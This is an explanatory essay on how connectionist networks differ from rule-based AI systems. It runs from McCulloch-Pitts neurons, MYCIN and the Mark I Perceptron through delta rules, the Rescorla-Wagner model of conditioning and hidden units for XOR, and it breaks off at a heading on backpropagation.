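# From written rules to trained weights: how connectionism changed the way AI systems are built, read and understood

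## Two ways to build an AI system: written rules and adjusted weights

Connectionism is an approach to artificial intelligence (AI) and the study of the mind that uses networks of simple computing elements loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each element, called a unit or formal neuron, adds up the numbers it receives from other units and uses the sum to produce its own number. A network's response to an input depends mostly on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. A training procedure, rather than a person, usually sets these weights. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them in small steps until the network responds well enough to a large collection of examples. Today's language models are very large networks of this kind.

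The main alternative is the rule-based system, a program whose knowledge people have written down as explicit symbolic rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the classical view is that information is stored in strings of symbols, as it is on a sheet of paper, while the connectionist view is that it is stored non-symbolically in the weights. Someone who wants to know why a rule-based program gave a particular answer can look for the rule, but with a trained network they have to work out what a long list of numbers does in combination.

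### A fire alarm built twice

The formal neuron dates from the Second World War, when the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the young logician Walter Pitts tried to describe nervous activity in the notation of logic. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, treated a nerve cell as an all-or-none device that at any moment either fires or stays silent. In the form that textbooks now use, the unit multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds the results, and compares the sum with a threshold θ:

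output = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ, and 0 otherwise.

The 1943 version had no fractional weights. A cell fired when enough of its excitatory connections were active at about the same time, but a single active inhibitory connection prevented it from firing. This veto was a matter of convenience, since McCulloch and Pitts proved that nets in which inhibition only raises the threshold have the same abilities, apart from their timing.

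Suppose a building needs an alarm that sounds when one detector registers smoke and another registers heat, but stays quiet for burnt toast or a sunny window. A programmer can write this as a rule:

IF smoke is present AND heat is present THEN sound the alarm.

A single unit can do the same job. Its first input is 1 when there is smoke, and its second is 1 when there is heat. If both weights are 1 and the threshold is 2, only the two signals together reach the threshold. The same is true with weights of 0.6 and 0.7 and a threshold of 1.

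| Smoke | Heat | Sum with weights 1 and 1 (threshold 2) | Sum with weights 0.6 and 0.7 (threshold 1) | Alarm in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 1 |

The two units behave identically. So do infinitely many others, because with a threshold of 1, any two weights work if each is below 1 and they add up to at least 1. The weight 0.7 therefore has no meaning by itself, unlike the words "AND heat is present". If it were raised to 1.1, heat alone would set off the alarm, and if it were lowered to 0.3, the alarm would never sound, even in a fire. Nobody could predict these effects from the 0.7 alone, because they depend on the threshold and the other weight. It is also impossible to tell from the numbers that the second input has anything to do with heat, because that depends on the wiring.

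With two inputs the loss is trivial, because anyone can recover the rule by trying all four cases and writing down the results. But the number of cases doubles with each further input, so twenty inputs give more than a million. The units in most later networks also produce graded values rather than just 0 or 1. The number a unit produces is called its activation. Activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training is over.

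A formal neuron is not mysterious in itself. McCulloch and Pitts did not train their nets. They assumed that a net's structure stays the same over time, and they gave a procedure for building a net from a logical specification. Their worked example reproduces an illusion of touch in which a cold object held briefly against the skin feels hot at first, but one held there longer feels only cold. They first specified when each cell should fire. The "heat" cell should fire if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and was silent two steps earlier; the "cold" cell should fire if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. They then built a net that met these conditions from small parts for delay, OR, AND, and AND-NOT. Such a net is designed as deliberately as any written rule, and its designers can say what each cell is for. The main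 difference between the two traditions is how the numbers in a system are set.

Working back from a net's behaviour to its structure is harder. McCulloch and Pitts pointed out that indefinitely many differently connected nets realise any given expression, so nobody can infer the net from a sample of its behaviour. They were thinking of brains and psychiatric patients, but the two alarm units are a small example of the same problem.

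### MYCIN and the replayed derivation

The best-documented example of the rule-based approach is MYCIN, a medical consultation program that Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford University in the 1970s. A physician typed in answers to questions about a patient with a serious infection, and the program listed the organisms that were probably responsible and recommended a drug treatment. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, gives one of its rules, Rule 009, in both the programming language LISP and English. If the organism is Gram-negative (a laboratory stain sorts most bacteria into positive and negative) and is a coccus, meaning round, then there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to the genus *Neisseria*. The rule gives this conclusion a certainty factor of 0.8, a measure of how strongly one should believe it if the premises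 were definitely true.

MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, its interpreter (the part of the program that applies the rules) went through the rules that draw conclusions about identity. When a premise required a fact that the program did not have, that fact became a new goal, which the interpreter pursued by trying more rules or asking the physician. A record called the history tree stored each goal, the rules tried for it, whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why it failed.

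The physician could reply to any question with the command WHY. In one consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question was whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. WHY displayed Rule 037 and separated its settled premises from its open ones. The program had already established that the organism was Gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule would give evidence of strength 0.8 that the organism was one of the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a large family of bacteria. A second WHY moved up a level to Rule 003, which used the family to determine the organism's identity. The command HOW moved down, to the basis for something already established. For the facultative growth, the program cited Rule 027, which had given 0.8 for "facultative" and 0.2 for "anaerobic". For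 the Gram stain, it printed "You said so", with the number of the question.

A reader could thus trace a MYCIN recommendation through numbered rules to the physician's own answers, and each rule was the same text that the interpreter had used. According to the chapter *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Shortliffe had added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in LISP, and the group then realised that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Translation was feasible because the rule authors built all their rules from a library of only 60 primitives. Scott and colleagues programmed their own knowledge of the interpreter into separate routines, one for each type of question, rather than trying to have the program read the interpreter's code. Part of every explanation therefore rested on the programmers' description of the system and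 not on the system itself.

MYCIN's advice was good, at least on the cases its developers tested. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, by Yu, Fagan and colleagues, describes a study first published in 1979 that compared MYCIN's prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases with those of five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student, and with the treatment each patient had actually received. A physician unfamiliar with the program's methods picked the cases. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all the prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one author was a computer. They found 65 percent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable. The faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent, ranging from 42.5 to 62.5, and the student scored 30 percent.

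MYCIN's lead over the best faculty member was only two ratings out of eighty. When Yu and colleagues counted the cases in which a majority of the judges approved, MYCIN and the treatment actually given tied at seven out of ten. The judges also disagreed with each other. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges, but the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the program down. Yu and colleagues named the small number of cases as their main limitation. Still, in a blind comparison, a program made of written rules performed about as well as specialists on a task that takes physicians years to learn. The study did not examine whether the program's explanations were any good.

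### What the rules left out

Scott and colleagues had said that printing the rules was enough of an explanation if the rules adequately showed why the program acted as it did. William Clancey, who had worked on the explanation facility, found that they often did not when he tried to turn MYCIN's rules into GUIDON, a teaching program for medical students. His account first appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1983. The later book version, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a one-line rule: if the patient is less than eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The rule has a biological reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and discolours the permanent teeth, and a social one, which is that people do not want black teeth. MYCIN contained neither reason, so it could print the rule and the rule above it but could not explain why the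 rule was right.

The missing reasons matter for treatment as well as teaching. A physician who knows the reason for a rule also knows when to break it, since tetracycline will not kill a child and the infection might. MYCIN could not tell that case from an ordinary one. When Clancey's group asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or offered slow and tentative rationalisations. A written rule can be as much a product of experience as a trained weight, and its author may be unable to say where it came from. Unlike the weight, though, the rule can be read as a claim about tetracycline and children, which someone else can then check.

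Clancey found other things that the rules did not state. One rule about meningitis required that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age clause is there to stop the program from asking whether a child drinks, but nothing in the notation distinguishes it from the clauses around it. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers reflected the order in which people had entered the rules. A student who asked why the program considered one hypothesis before another could therefore get a true answer that contained no medical reasoning. Where the order of clauses did reflect a plan, only the rule's author knew it. Clancey and his colleagues later rebuilt the rule base to make such things explicit, and they needed many hours with the original authors to work out what the rules were for.

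Clancey came to doubt that fuller notes would have closed the gap. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalled that the group had once thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By then he saw it instead as a design rationale written after the fact, which helps later readers interpret and improve the rule but does not prove it right.

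Large rule sets were also hard to maintain. XCON was a rule-based program that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to configure its computer systems. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that over seven years it had grown to 6,200 rules, of which about half changed every year. It still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new rule language largely for that reason. Wright (1993) likewise called the effort of keeping the rules current, consistent and valid the system's most serious drawback. Some of this effort was needed because DEC's products kept changing, and any system that stores facts about products, including a trained network, has to be updated when they change. The difficulty specific to rules is that each one is readable on its own, but the program's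 behaviour comes from thousands of them together, so reading Rule 003 does not tell a maintainer what will happen elsewhere when someone edits it.

So rule-based systems, the baseline against which people judge neural networks, explain less than they seem to. Their rules gave an accurate trace of the steps in words, but often no reasons for those steps. A trained network does not provide even a trace in words. One can make a complete and accurate list of every multiplication and addition that led to an output, but no line of it is a statement about bacteria or drugs.

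### The teacher who does not know what is going on inside

The contrast is older than MYCIN and the large trained networks. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing explained that to make a machine imitate a person doing a calculation, a programmer asks the person how they do it and translates the answer into a table of instructions. Near the end of the paper, he proposed another way to build an intelligent machine, which was to write a program for something like a child's mind and then educate it. He had tried a small version of this himself, using rewards and punishments.

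Turing saw a drawback of the second route. The teacher of a learning machine, he wrote, will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", although able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the aim is a clear mental picture of the state of the machine at each moment. He added, in a remark people tend to leave out, that one reaches this aim only "with a struggle". He thought most of the programs one could put into a machine would make it do something nobody could make sense of. Clancey's years with the MYCIN rules support Turing's view that written programs are not transparent by nature.

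People may fail to understand a system because they cannot see its contents, or because they can see them but cannot interpret them. Another of Turing's examples illustrates the first case. He had set up a small program on the computer at Manchester that answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to an untried number. Turing himself understood the program because he had written its instructions. Someone who has trained a network is in the second position. They can print out every weight, which is equivalent to having Turing's complete instruction table, but the printout does not help them in the way the table helped Turing, because nobody chose each weight for a particular purpose.

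Turing also explained how a learning machine's rules can change, even though they are supposed to describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He replied that the basic rules stay fixed, while learning changes humbler rules that have "only an ephemeral validity". This distinction fits neural networks well. People write the code that multiplies inputs by weights, adds them up and adjusts the weights after each example, and they can account for every line of it. A trained network is therefore a written program too, but nobody wrote the weights, and nearly everything of interest about the network's behaviour depends on them. Turing was not making a prediction about networks of formal neurons, however. He was speaking of learning machines in general, some of which might have a whole system of logic built in.

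Interest in connectionism rose and fell over the following decades. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt raised high expectations with his perceptron, which added trainable weights to the formal neuron. Interest fell around the end of the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a mathematical analysis of what simple perceptrons cannot compute, and over the next two decades rule-based programs such as MYCIN and XCON attracted much of the attention. Connectionism revived in the mid-1980s with a practical method for training networks of several layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among its early successes a 1986 network that produced the past tense of English verbs and NETtalk (1987), which learned to pronounce written English. The past-tense network set off a long dispute over whether networks can master rules. Training in those years could take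 days or weeks even for modest tasks, and during the 1990s and early 2000s many machine learning researchers preferred other statistical methods. Faster processors and much larger datasets then made networks more attractive. In 2012 a deep network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and within a decade networks trained to predict text had become the main line of work in AI.

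## Training as conditioning: reward, punishment and error correction

Two years before he wrote about the teacher who does not know what is going on inside the machine, Turing designed a machine for such a teacher to train. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory that was first published in 1968, Turing (1948) considered what he called unorganised machines. Their structure is largely random or unfinished at the start, and they become useful only through outside interference. The report includes networks of simple two-state units, but the P-type, the machine he proposed to train by reward and punishment, was a computer with most of its instructions missing, not a network.

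An ordinary computing machine follows a complete table, which specifies what the machine does in every situation and which situation comes next. The P-type machine starts with a mostly blank table. When the machine reaches a blank entry, it fills the entry in at random, marks it as tentative and acts on it. The trainer can send a pleasure signal, which makes all the tentative entries permanent, or a pain signal, which cancels them all so that the machine chooses again at random the next time it reaches those blanks.

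Suppose the machine has filled three blanks since the last signal, and two of the three choices suit the trainer. A pain signal erases all three choices and a pleasure signal makes all three permanent, so neither shows which one was wrong. Turing taught a machine a few things in a trial of rewards and punishments, but in his 1950 paper he called the method "too unorthodox" for the trial to count as a success.

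The same paper also argues that reward and punishment can only be part of teaching. If the teacher has no other way to communicate, Turing wrote, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A signal with two possible values can at best halve the remaining possibilities, so picking out one behaviour from a million takes at least twenty signals. Turing gave the example of a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, and who ends up very sore because every wrong guess earns a blow. He concluded that a learning machine also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language in which the teacher can give it orders.

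Even a machine trained only by reward depends on some written specification, because somebody has to decide what counts as a reward. *Artificial Intelligence Using P-Type Unorganised Machines*, which put Turing's design into practice much later, explicitly defined pain for each kind of body the machine controlled, and defined pleasure as the reduction of that body's drives.

### Operating the Mark I Perceptron

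Rosenblatt's group at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo, New York, let the trainer give the machine more information. Their Mark I Perceptron was an electromechanical machine that learned to sort flat patterns into classes. The *Mark I Perceptron Operators' Manual* (Hay, Lynch and Smith, 1960) explained how to run it, for readers who did not need to know the theory.

The machine had three layers of units. The first was 400 photocells in a 20 × 20 grid, mounted where the film would go in a camera. Each photocell was either on or off. Wires ran from the photocells to 512 association units. A computer program chose the connections pseudo-randomly so that nobody's intentions would bias the machine, and people plugged in the wires by hand. Misplaced lines can easily break a written program, but according to the manual, random wiring errors would do no harm. People who found that mistakes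 had left a photocell with no free sockets were therefore supposed to use the one next to it.

An association unit added up the signals from its photocells, counting some as positive and some as negative, and switched on if the sum exceeded a threshold. It then sent a response unit a voltage between −11 and +11 volts, set by a potentiometer, a variable resistor turned by a small electric motor. This voltage was the association unit's weight, and the positions of the 512 potentiometers, in the manual's words, "constitute the memory of the perceptron". Each of the eight response units in the last layer added the voltages from the active association units connected to it and took the value 1 if the total exceeded a threshold of a few millivolts, and 0 otherwise. The operator could read these values from a row of lights.

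Training changed only the potentiometers. The simpler procedure, forced learning, went as follows:

1. The operator placed a pattern in front of the camera.
2. With a switch for each response unit, the operator set the wanted values, 1 or 0.
3. The operator switched the machine from its READY state to its RESPOND state. In the usual setting, the motors of the active association units now turned one way if their response unit stood at 1 and the other way if it stood at 0, so that the same pattern would tend to produce the wanted value in future.
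4. After a set interval, from a fraction of a second to about a minute, the operator switched the machine back to READY.

The group partly automated this procedure with a slide projector. Each slide had a small hole near its edge, and light through the hole fell on a photocell in the top row of the grid, which the operator had rewired to set the response units. The hole thus encoded the correct answer for each picture, making the slides what machine learning researchers now call a labelled training set.

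In forced learning the machine's own response made no difference, so the motors turned even if the machine would already have answered correctly. The simplest version of the circuit therefore required the operator to show every class equally often. Otherwise, an association unit that was active for patterns of two classes would drift towards whichever class came up more. The second procedure, error correction, changed the weights only after a mistake:

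1. The operator presented a pattern.
2. The operator switched the machine to RESPOND, and it gave its own answer.
3. The operator noted which response units were wrong.
4. For each wrong unit, the operator threw its switch. This closed a circuit that fed a voltage back to the motors of the active association units behind the error.
5. Every few seconds the operator switched to READY and back to RESPOND, to see whether the answer had changed.
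6. When a response unit had changed to the correct value, the operator returned its switch to neutral.
7. When all the response units were correct, the operator returned the machine to READY and could go on to the next pattern.

Hay and colleagues noted that the operator could turn the switch in step 4 either way. The circuit lowered the active weights if the response unit was wrongly on and raised them if it was wrongly off, so the operator only had to indicate that the response was wrong. But because a response unit has just two values, marking it as wrong amounts to giving the right answer.

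Like Turing's teacher, the operator did not need to know what any association unit responded to. According to the manual, error correction generally led to better learning than forced learning. The manual cites Rosenblatt's report on the convergence of such procedures, which he had finished the same month.

Erasing what the machine had learned took three steps. The operator drove all the weights to a negative voltage, let them decay towards zero, and then had a separate circuit bring their average to zero. The first step alone took about ten minutes, until the motors fell silent. Decay by itself was not enough because the motors stopped turning below a minimum voltage, so each potentiometer kept a small remainder with the same sign as its old value.

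### The perceptron rule and the Widrow-Hoff rule

The error-correction cycle corresponds to a short formula. Let x be an input to a unit, w the weight on that input, y the unit's output (0 or 1) and t the target, the output that the trainer wants. After each example, the perceptron rule changes every weight by

change in w = η × (t − y) × x.

The learning rate η (eta) is a small positive number that sets the size of the steps. If the output is right, t − y is 0 and nothing changes. If the unit didn't fire when it should have, t − y is 1, and the weights on all active inputs go up. If it fired when it shouldn't have, t − y is −1, and those weights go down. Weights on inputs that were 0 stay the same, because those inputs didn't contribute to the mistake. The Mark I procedure differed slightly from the formula, because the operator kept correcting until the answer changed instead of making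 one step of fixed size.

The first example is the fire alarm from the previous section, which should sound only when there is both smoke and heat. Its threshold is 1, η is 0.3, and the weights start at unsuitable values of 1.2 for smoke and 0 for heat. The table omits the case with neither signal because it never changes a weight.

| Example | Sum | Alarm | Target | Smoke weight afterwards | Heat weight afterwards |
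|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke only | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Heat only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Smoke only | 1.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Heat only | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

After three corrections the alarm works, and further training changes nothing. If both weights had started at 0, the same training would have left them both at 0.6. Nobody programmed the rule "smoke and heat" into the alarm in either case.

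In this example the corrections partly undo each other, because the third lesson restored the smoke weight to the value it had before the first lesson lowered it. Even so, the perceptron convergence theorem guarantees that the corrections eventually stop if some setting of the weights and threshold gets every training example right. The perceptron rule will find such a setting after a finite number of corrections, whatever the starting values and the order of the examples, as long as each example keeps coming back. The rule adjusts the threshold too, by treating it as one more weight on an input that is always on.

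The proof represents each example as a list of numbers z, with all the signs reversed if the target is 0, so that a weight list w classifies it correctly when w·z (the sum of the products of matching entries) is positive. Suppose a list u of Euclidean length 1 solves the task, with u·z at least γ > 0 for every example, and let R be the length of the longest example. Training starts from w = 0 with η = 1. Each mistake adds the current z to w, which raises u·w by at least γ, so after k mistakes w has a length of at least kγ. The rule adds z only when w·z is zero or negative, so each mistake raises the squared length of w by at most R², and after k mistakes the squared length is at most kR². Therefore k²γ² ≤ kR², and the number of mistakes k cannot exceed R²/γ².

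The condition that a solution exists excludes some very simple tasks. No single unit can sound an alarm for smoke alone or heat alone but stay silent for both. Each weight would have to reach the threshold by itself, while their sum stayed below it. This is impossible because the threshold must be positive for the alarm to stay silent when there is neither smoke nor heat. On such a task the perceptron rule never stops making corrections. Tasks that a single unit can solve are called linearly separable, because a straight line (or its equivalent in more dimensions) can separate the examples that should switch the unit on from those that should not. In the Mark I, the patterns of activity in the 512 association units had to be separable, and the random wiring in front of those units was fixed during training. Teaching such intermediate units what to respond to took a different method. The theorem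 also covers only the examples used in training, not how the unit will treat new ones.

In the same year as the Mark I manual, the engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published a rule that looks almost the same. It measures the error on the weighted sum s, before the unit compares it with a threshold:

change in w = η × (t − s) × x, where s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

In the finished alarm, smoke and heat together give a sum of 1.2. The alarm correctly sounds, so the perceptron rule doesn't change the weights. The Widrow-Hoff rule still does, because the sum exceeds the target of 1. The error is −0.2, so with η at 0.3 the rule lowers both weights by 0.06.

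Measuring the error this way makes the squared error (t − s)² a smooth function of the weights, so the Widrow-Hoff rule can move them in the direction that reduces it fastest for the current example. With small steps, the weights settle close to the values with the lowest average squared error, even on tasks that no set of weights solves perfectly. However, the perceptron theorem's guarantee no longer applies, because the weights with the lowest average squared error sometimes misclassify an example that other weights would classify correctly. The perceptron and Widrow-Hoff rules are both error-correction rules, or delta rules, which change each weight in proportion to its input and to the difference between a wanted and an actual value.

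### The same rule in animal learning

In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Ivan Pavlov studied in dogs. An animal repeatedly receives a cue, such as a light or a tone, followed by an outcome that matters to it, such as food or a mild shock, and comes to respond to the cue as it would to the outcome. Psychologists had long supposed that it was enough for the two to occur close together in time. Rescorla and Wagner proposed that animals learn only when the outcome surprises them. Their equation for the change in V, the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, is

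change in V = α × β × (λ − ΣV).

α (alpha) measures how noticeable the cue is, and β (beta) is a learning rate that depends on the outcome. λ (lambda) is the strongest association that the outcome can support, and it is 0 on trials without the outcome. ΣV is the sum of the associative strengths of all the cues present, which represents how strongly the animal expects the outcome. The strengths of absent cues do not change.

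Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, sets out the correspondence with the delta rule, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto first pointed out in 1981:

| Widrow-Hoff rule | Rescorla-Wagner model |
|---|---|
| Input x (1 or 0) | Cue present or absent |
| Weight w | Associative strength V |
| Weighted sum s | Total expectation ΣV |
| Target t | λ with the outcome, 0 without it |
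| Learning rate η | α × β |

With these substitutions, the two equations are the same. Sutton and Barto remarked that one was meant to account for animal behaviour and the other to find approximate solutions to sets of linear equations. They took the coincidence as a sign that the rules capture some essential ingredient of adaptive behaviour. A more cautious reading is that anyone who wants to reduce a prediction error in small steps, sharing the correction among the inputs present, will soon arrive at this formula.

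Rescorla and Wagner mainly wanted to explain blocking, an effect Leon Kamin described in the late 1960s. Kamin trained one group of animals to expect an outcome after cue A, then presented A together with a new cue, B, followed by the same outcome. A second group received only the second stage. When he tested B alone, the first group responded to it less, even though B had preceded the outcome equally often for both groups.

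The equation reproduces this. If λ is 1 and α × β is 0.2 for both cues, A's strength rises in the first stage from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.36 and 0.488, and approaches 1 as trials continue. When B is added, A already predicts the outcome in full. The error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so B's strength stays at 0 however many trials follow.

For the animals without the first stage, both strengths start at 0. On the first trial the error is 1, and each cue gains 0.2. The sum is now 0.4 and the error 0.6, so each gains another 0.12 and reaches 0.32. After the third trial both stand at 0.392. They approach 0.5 each, since at that point the sum is 1 and the error is gone. (If A were twice as noticeable as B, it would take two thirds of the total and leave B one third, an effect that psychologists call overshadowing.)

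The last stage of training was the same for both groups, and both now fully expect the outcome when given A and B together. But one group has learned weights of 1 for A and 0 for B, while the other has learned 0.5 for each. Further training on the pair will not change these weights, because neither group makes an error to learn from. The weights therefore depend on the order of the training as well as its content. Someone who knew only the last stage of training, and tested the system only on examples from that stage, could not tell which weights it had, although a test with B alone would show the difference.

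Dawson simulated the blocking experiment with a modern perceptron whose output, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sum s increases, instead of switching abruptly. The rule also trained a bias, a number added to the sum on every trial. B's weight ended at 0.77 in a typical network trained only on the pair, and at −0.03 in one that had first learned about A. The responses to B alone differed much less, averaging 0.81 without the earlier training on A and 0.76 with it.

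The bias explains the discrepancy. In the pretrained network it had reached 1.11, which by itself produces an output of about 0.75, so the network responded almost as strongly to no cue as it did to B. In the other network, the bias alone produces about 0.68, and adding B raises this to 0.82. Dawson had not included any trials with no cue and no outcome, so neither network had been trained to give a low output when no cue was present. Someone who saw only the strong responses to B would have wrongly concluded that both networks had learned about it.

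### Where the comparison with conditioning fails

Dawson found that a perceptron and the Rescorla-Wagner model often make different predictions, which they should not do if their learning rules are the same. His clearest example is an effect called overexpectation. An experimenter trains an animal on cue A and cue B separately until each fully predicts the outcome, then presents the two together. Afterwards the animal responds less to each cue alone, even though the outcome still followed every time the cues appeared together. Experimenters have found this in rats and pigeons.

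The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts overexpectation. Both cues start the second stage with a strength of 1, so when they are presented together the animal expects 2 and gets 1. The error is −1, and with a learning rate of 0.2 both strengths fall to 0.8 on the first trial and eventually to 0.5. Dawson and Marcia Spetch showed in 2005 that a perceptron with a graded output learns nothing in the second stage. Either cue alone already switches it on, and the two together correctly switch it on more firmly, so there is nothing to correct. When Dawson and Spetch replaced the output function with a bell-shaped one, which falls again if the sum is too high, the pair wrongly switched the unit off. The resulting corrections lowered the response to each single cue below 0.5, as overexpectation requires.

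The perceptron and the Rescorla-Wagner model share a learning rule but disagree because the perceptron's output levels off. Dawson's explanation is that the two are equivalent as descriptions of what is being computed but not as procedures. A perceptron must produce a response before its weights can change, while the Rescorla-Wagner equation has no term for responses. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a unit whose output is simply its weighted sum also responds before it learns, yet it would show overexpectation by responding with 2 to a target of 1. Earlier proofs of the equivalence had assumed a unit of this simple kind, which learns by the Widrow-Hoff rule. Dawson extended the proof to graded outputs by redefining the total association as λ times the output, which can never exceed λ, whereas Rescorla and Wagner's total was a plain sum that could.

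On several other effects, the graded perceptron matches real animals more closely than the Rescorla-Wagner model does. For example, animals learn more slowly about a cue they have already met without any outcome. The Rescorla-Wagner model predicts no such delay, because there is no error when no outcome is expected and none occurs. Dawson's networks showed a tiny delay, needing on average 428 passes through the training examples instead of 421. He warned against taking such results as proof that the perceptron is the better model, since a different output function fixes some failures and causes others.

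Neither the Rescorla-Wagner model nor Dawson's perceptron fully describes animal learning. Miller, Barnet and Grahame counted 18 successes and 23 failures of the model in 1995. Blocking also has exceptions. In 1977, Hall, Mackintosh and colleagues taught animals that a weak cue predicted an outcome, then added a stronger cue, and the weak one gradually lost control of the animals' behaviour. Both the model and the perceptron predict that the old cue should block the new one. Pavlov had also observed that a response that has died out can return after a rest, without new training. A perceptron cannot reproduce this recovery, because its weights change only when the learning rule is applied.

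Conditioning therefore describes the form of the training well, with its repeated examples and small corrections driven by error, but this resemblance is poor evidence that a trained network has learned what an animal would have learned from the same experience. The overexpectation result also matters for understanding networks, because predicting what the network would learn required knowing the shape of its output function as well as the learning rule and the training examples.

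### Being corrected and being rewarded

The word "conditioning" covers two kinds of teaching signal. In Pavlov's experiments, the food arrives whatever the dog does, so it works more like a right answer, which the dog can compare with its expectation, than like a reward for good behaviour. The target t in the delta rule works the same way. In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on what the animal has just done, as when a rat presses a lever and gets food. Turing's pleasure and pain signals are of this second kind. The Mark I's controls had labels such as POSITIVE REINFORCEMENT, which suggests reward, but they only set the direction in which the motors turned.

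In the Mark I, error correction gave the machine much more information than reward or punishment for the whole answer would have. Its eight response units could produce 256 combinations of answers. An operator using the error-correction cycle marked each wrong unit separately, which identified the right combination after a single attempt. If the operator could only have signalled "right" or "wrong" for the whole combination, "wrong" would have ruled out one possibility and left 255. A machine that tried combinations in random order without repeating any would have needed about 128 attempts on average to find the right answer for a single pattern.

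Error correction also shows which weights to change. The delta rule multiplies the error by each input, so it adjusts only the weights that contributed to the answer, each in a direction that reduces the error. With only a reward, the learner has to find out by trial which of its many recent choices led to it. The P-type machine could not do this because it kept or discarded all those choices together. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that works with rewards, does it by comparing the results of many attempts.

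But a teacher needs to know less to give a reward than to correct an error. The operator of the Mark I had to know the correct value of every response unit for every pattern, while someone who gives rewards only has to recognise a good result, not know how to produce it. Today's language models learn from both kinds of signal. They are first trained to predict the next word of existing texts, which supply the right answer every time. Later, developers also reward them for whole answers or solutions, for which there is often no single correct text that could have been written beforehand.

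## Training hidden units: how networks form features nobody specified

An alarm that sounds for smoke alone or heat alone, but not for both, computes exclusive or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. As the previous section showed, no single unit can compute it. In *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) explained that when inputs connect directly to outputs, similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs. This happens because each input adds the same amount to the sum regardless of the others. XOR requires the opposite, since (0, 0) and (1, 1) differ in both positions but need the same output, while (0, 0) and (1, 0) differ in only one and need different outputs.

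### XOR with two hidden units

Adding two units between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Each receives both inputs with weights of 1. One has a threshold of 1, so it fires when at least one input is on. The other has a threshold of 2, so it fires only when both are on, like the original fire alarm. The output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −1, and has a threshold of 1.

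| Inputs | "At least one" unit | "Both" unit | Sum at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The output unit now has an easier task, though it is no more powerful than before. The two inputs that should switch it on, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both reach it as the pattern (1, 0). On a graph, a straight line separates this pattern from the only others that can reach it, (0, 0) and (1, 1).

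The two added units are hidden units, so the task does not specify what they should do. Their nonlinear threshold is essential. If they only passed on their weighted sums, the output would still be a weighted sum of the original inputs, and the extra layer would add nothing.

Minsky and Papert had already pointed out that with enough hidden units and the right connections, a network can produce any mapping from input patterns to outputs. The difficulty was finding those connections. In the XOR example, a person chose the features "at least one" and "both" because they understood the problem. The training data contains only the four input patterns and the right output for each. The error-correction rule requires a target for every unit whose weights it changes, and the data includes no targets for the hidden units. If the output is wrong, the example does not show whether a hidden unit is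 responding to the wrong patterns or the output unit is giving it the wrong weight.

Even a better-informed teacher could not supply the one correct answer, because there is more than one. Rumelhart and colleagues drew another solution in which the inputs also connect directly to the output. With those connections, the network needs only one hidden unit, which detects when both inputs are on.

Researchers had found ways to avoid the problem. Some left the connections into the hidden units fixed, as in the Mark I. Others designed the intermediate representation themselves, as Rumelhart and James McClelland did for their past-tense network. A third option was to let the hidden units group similar inputs without a teacher, but as Rumelhart and colleagues noted, nothing then ensures that the groups are useful for the task.

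### Backpropagation through a chain of two weights

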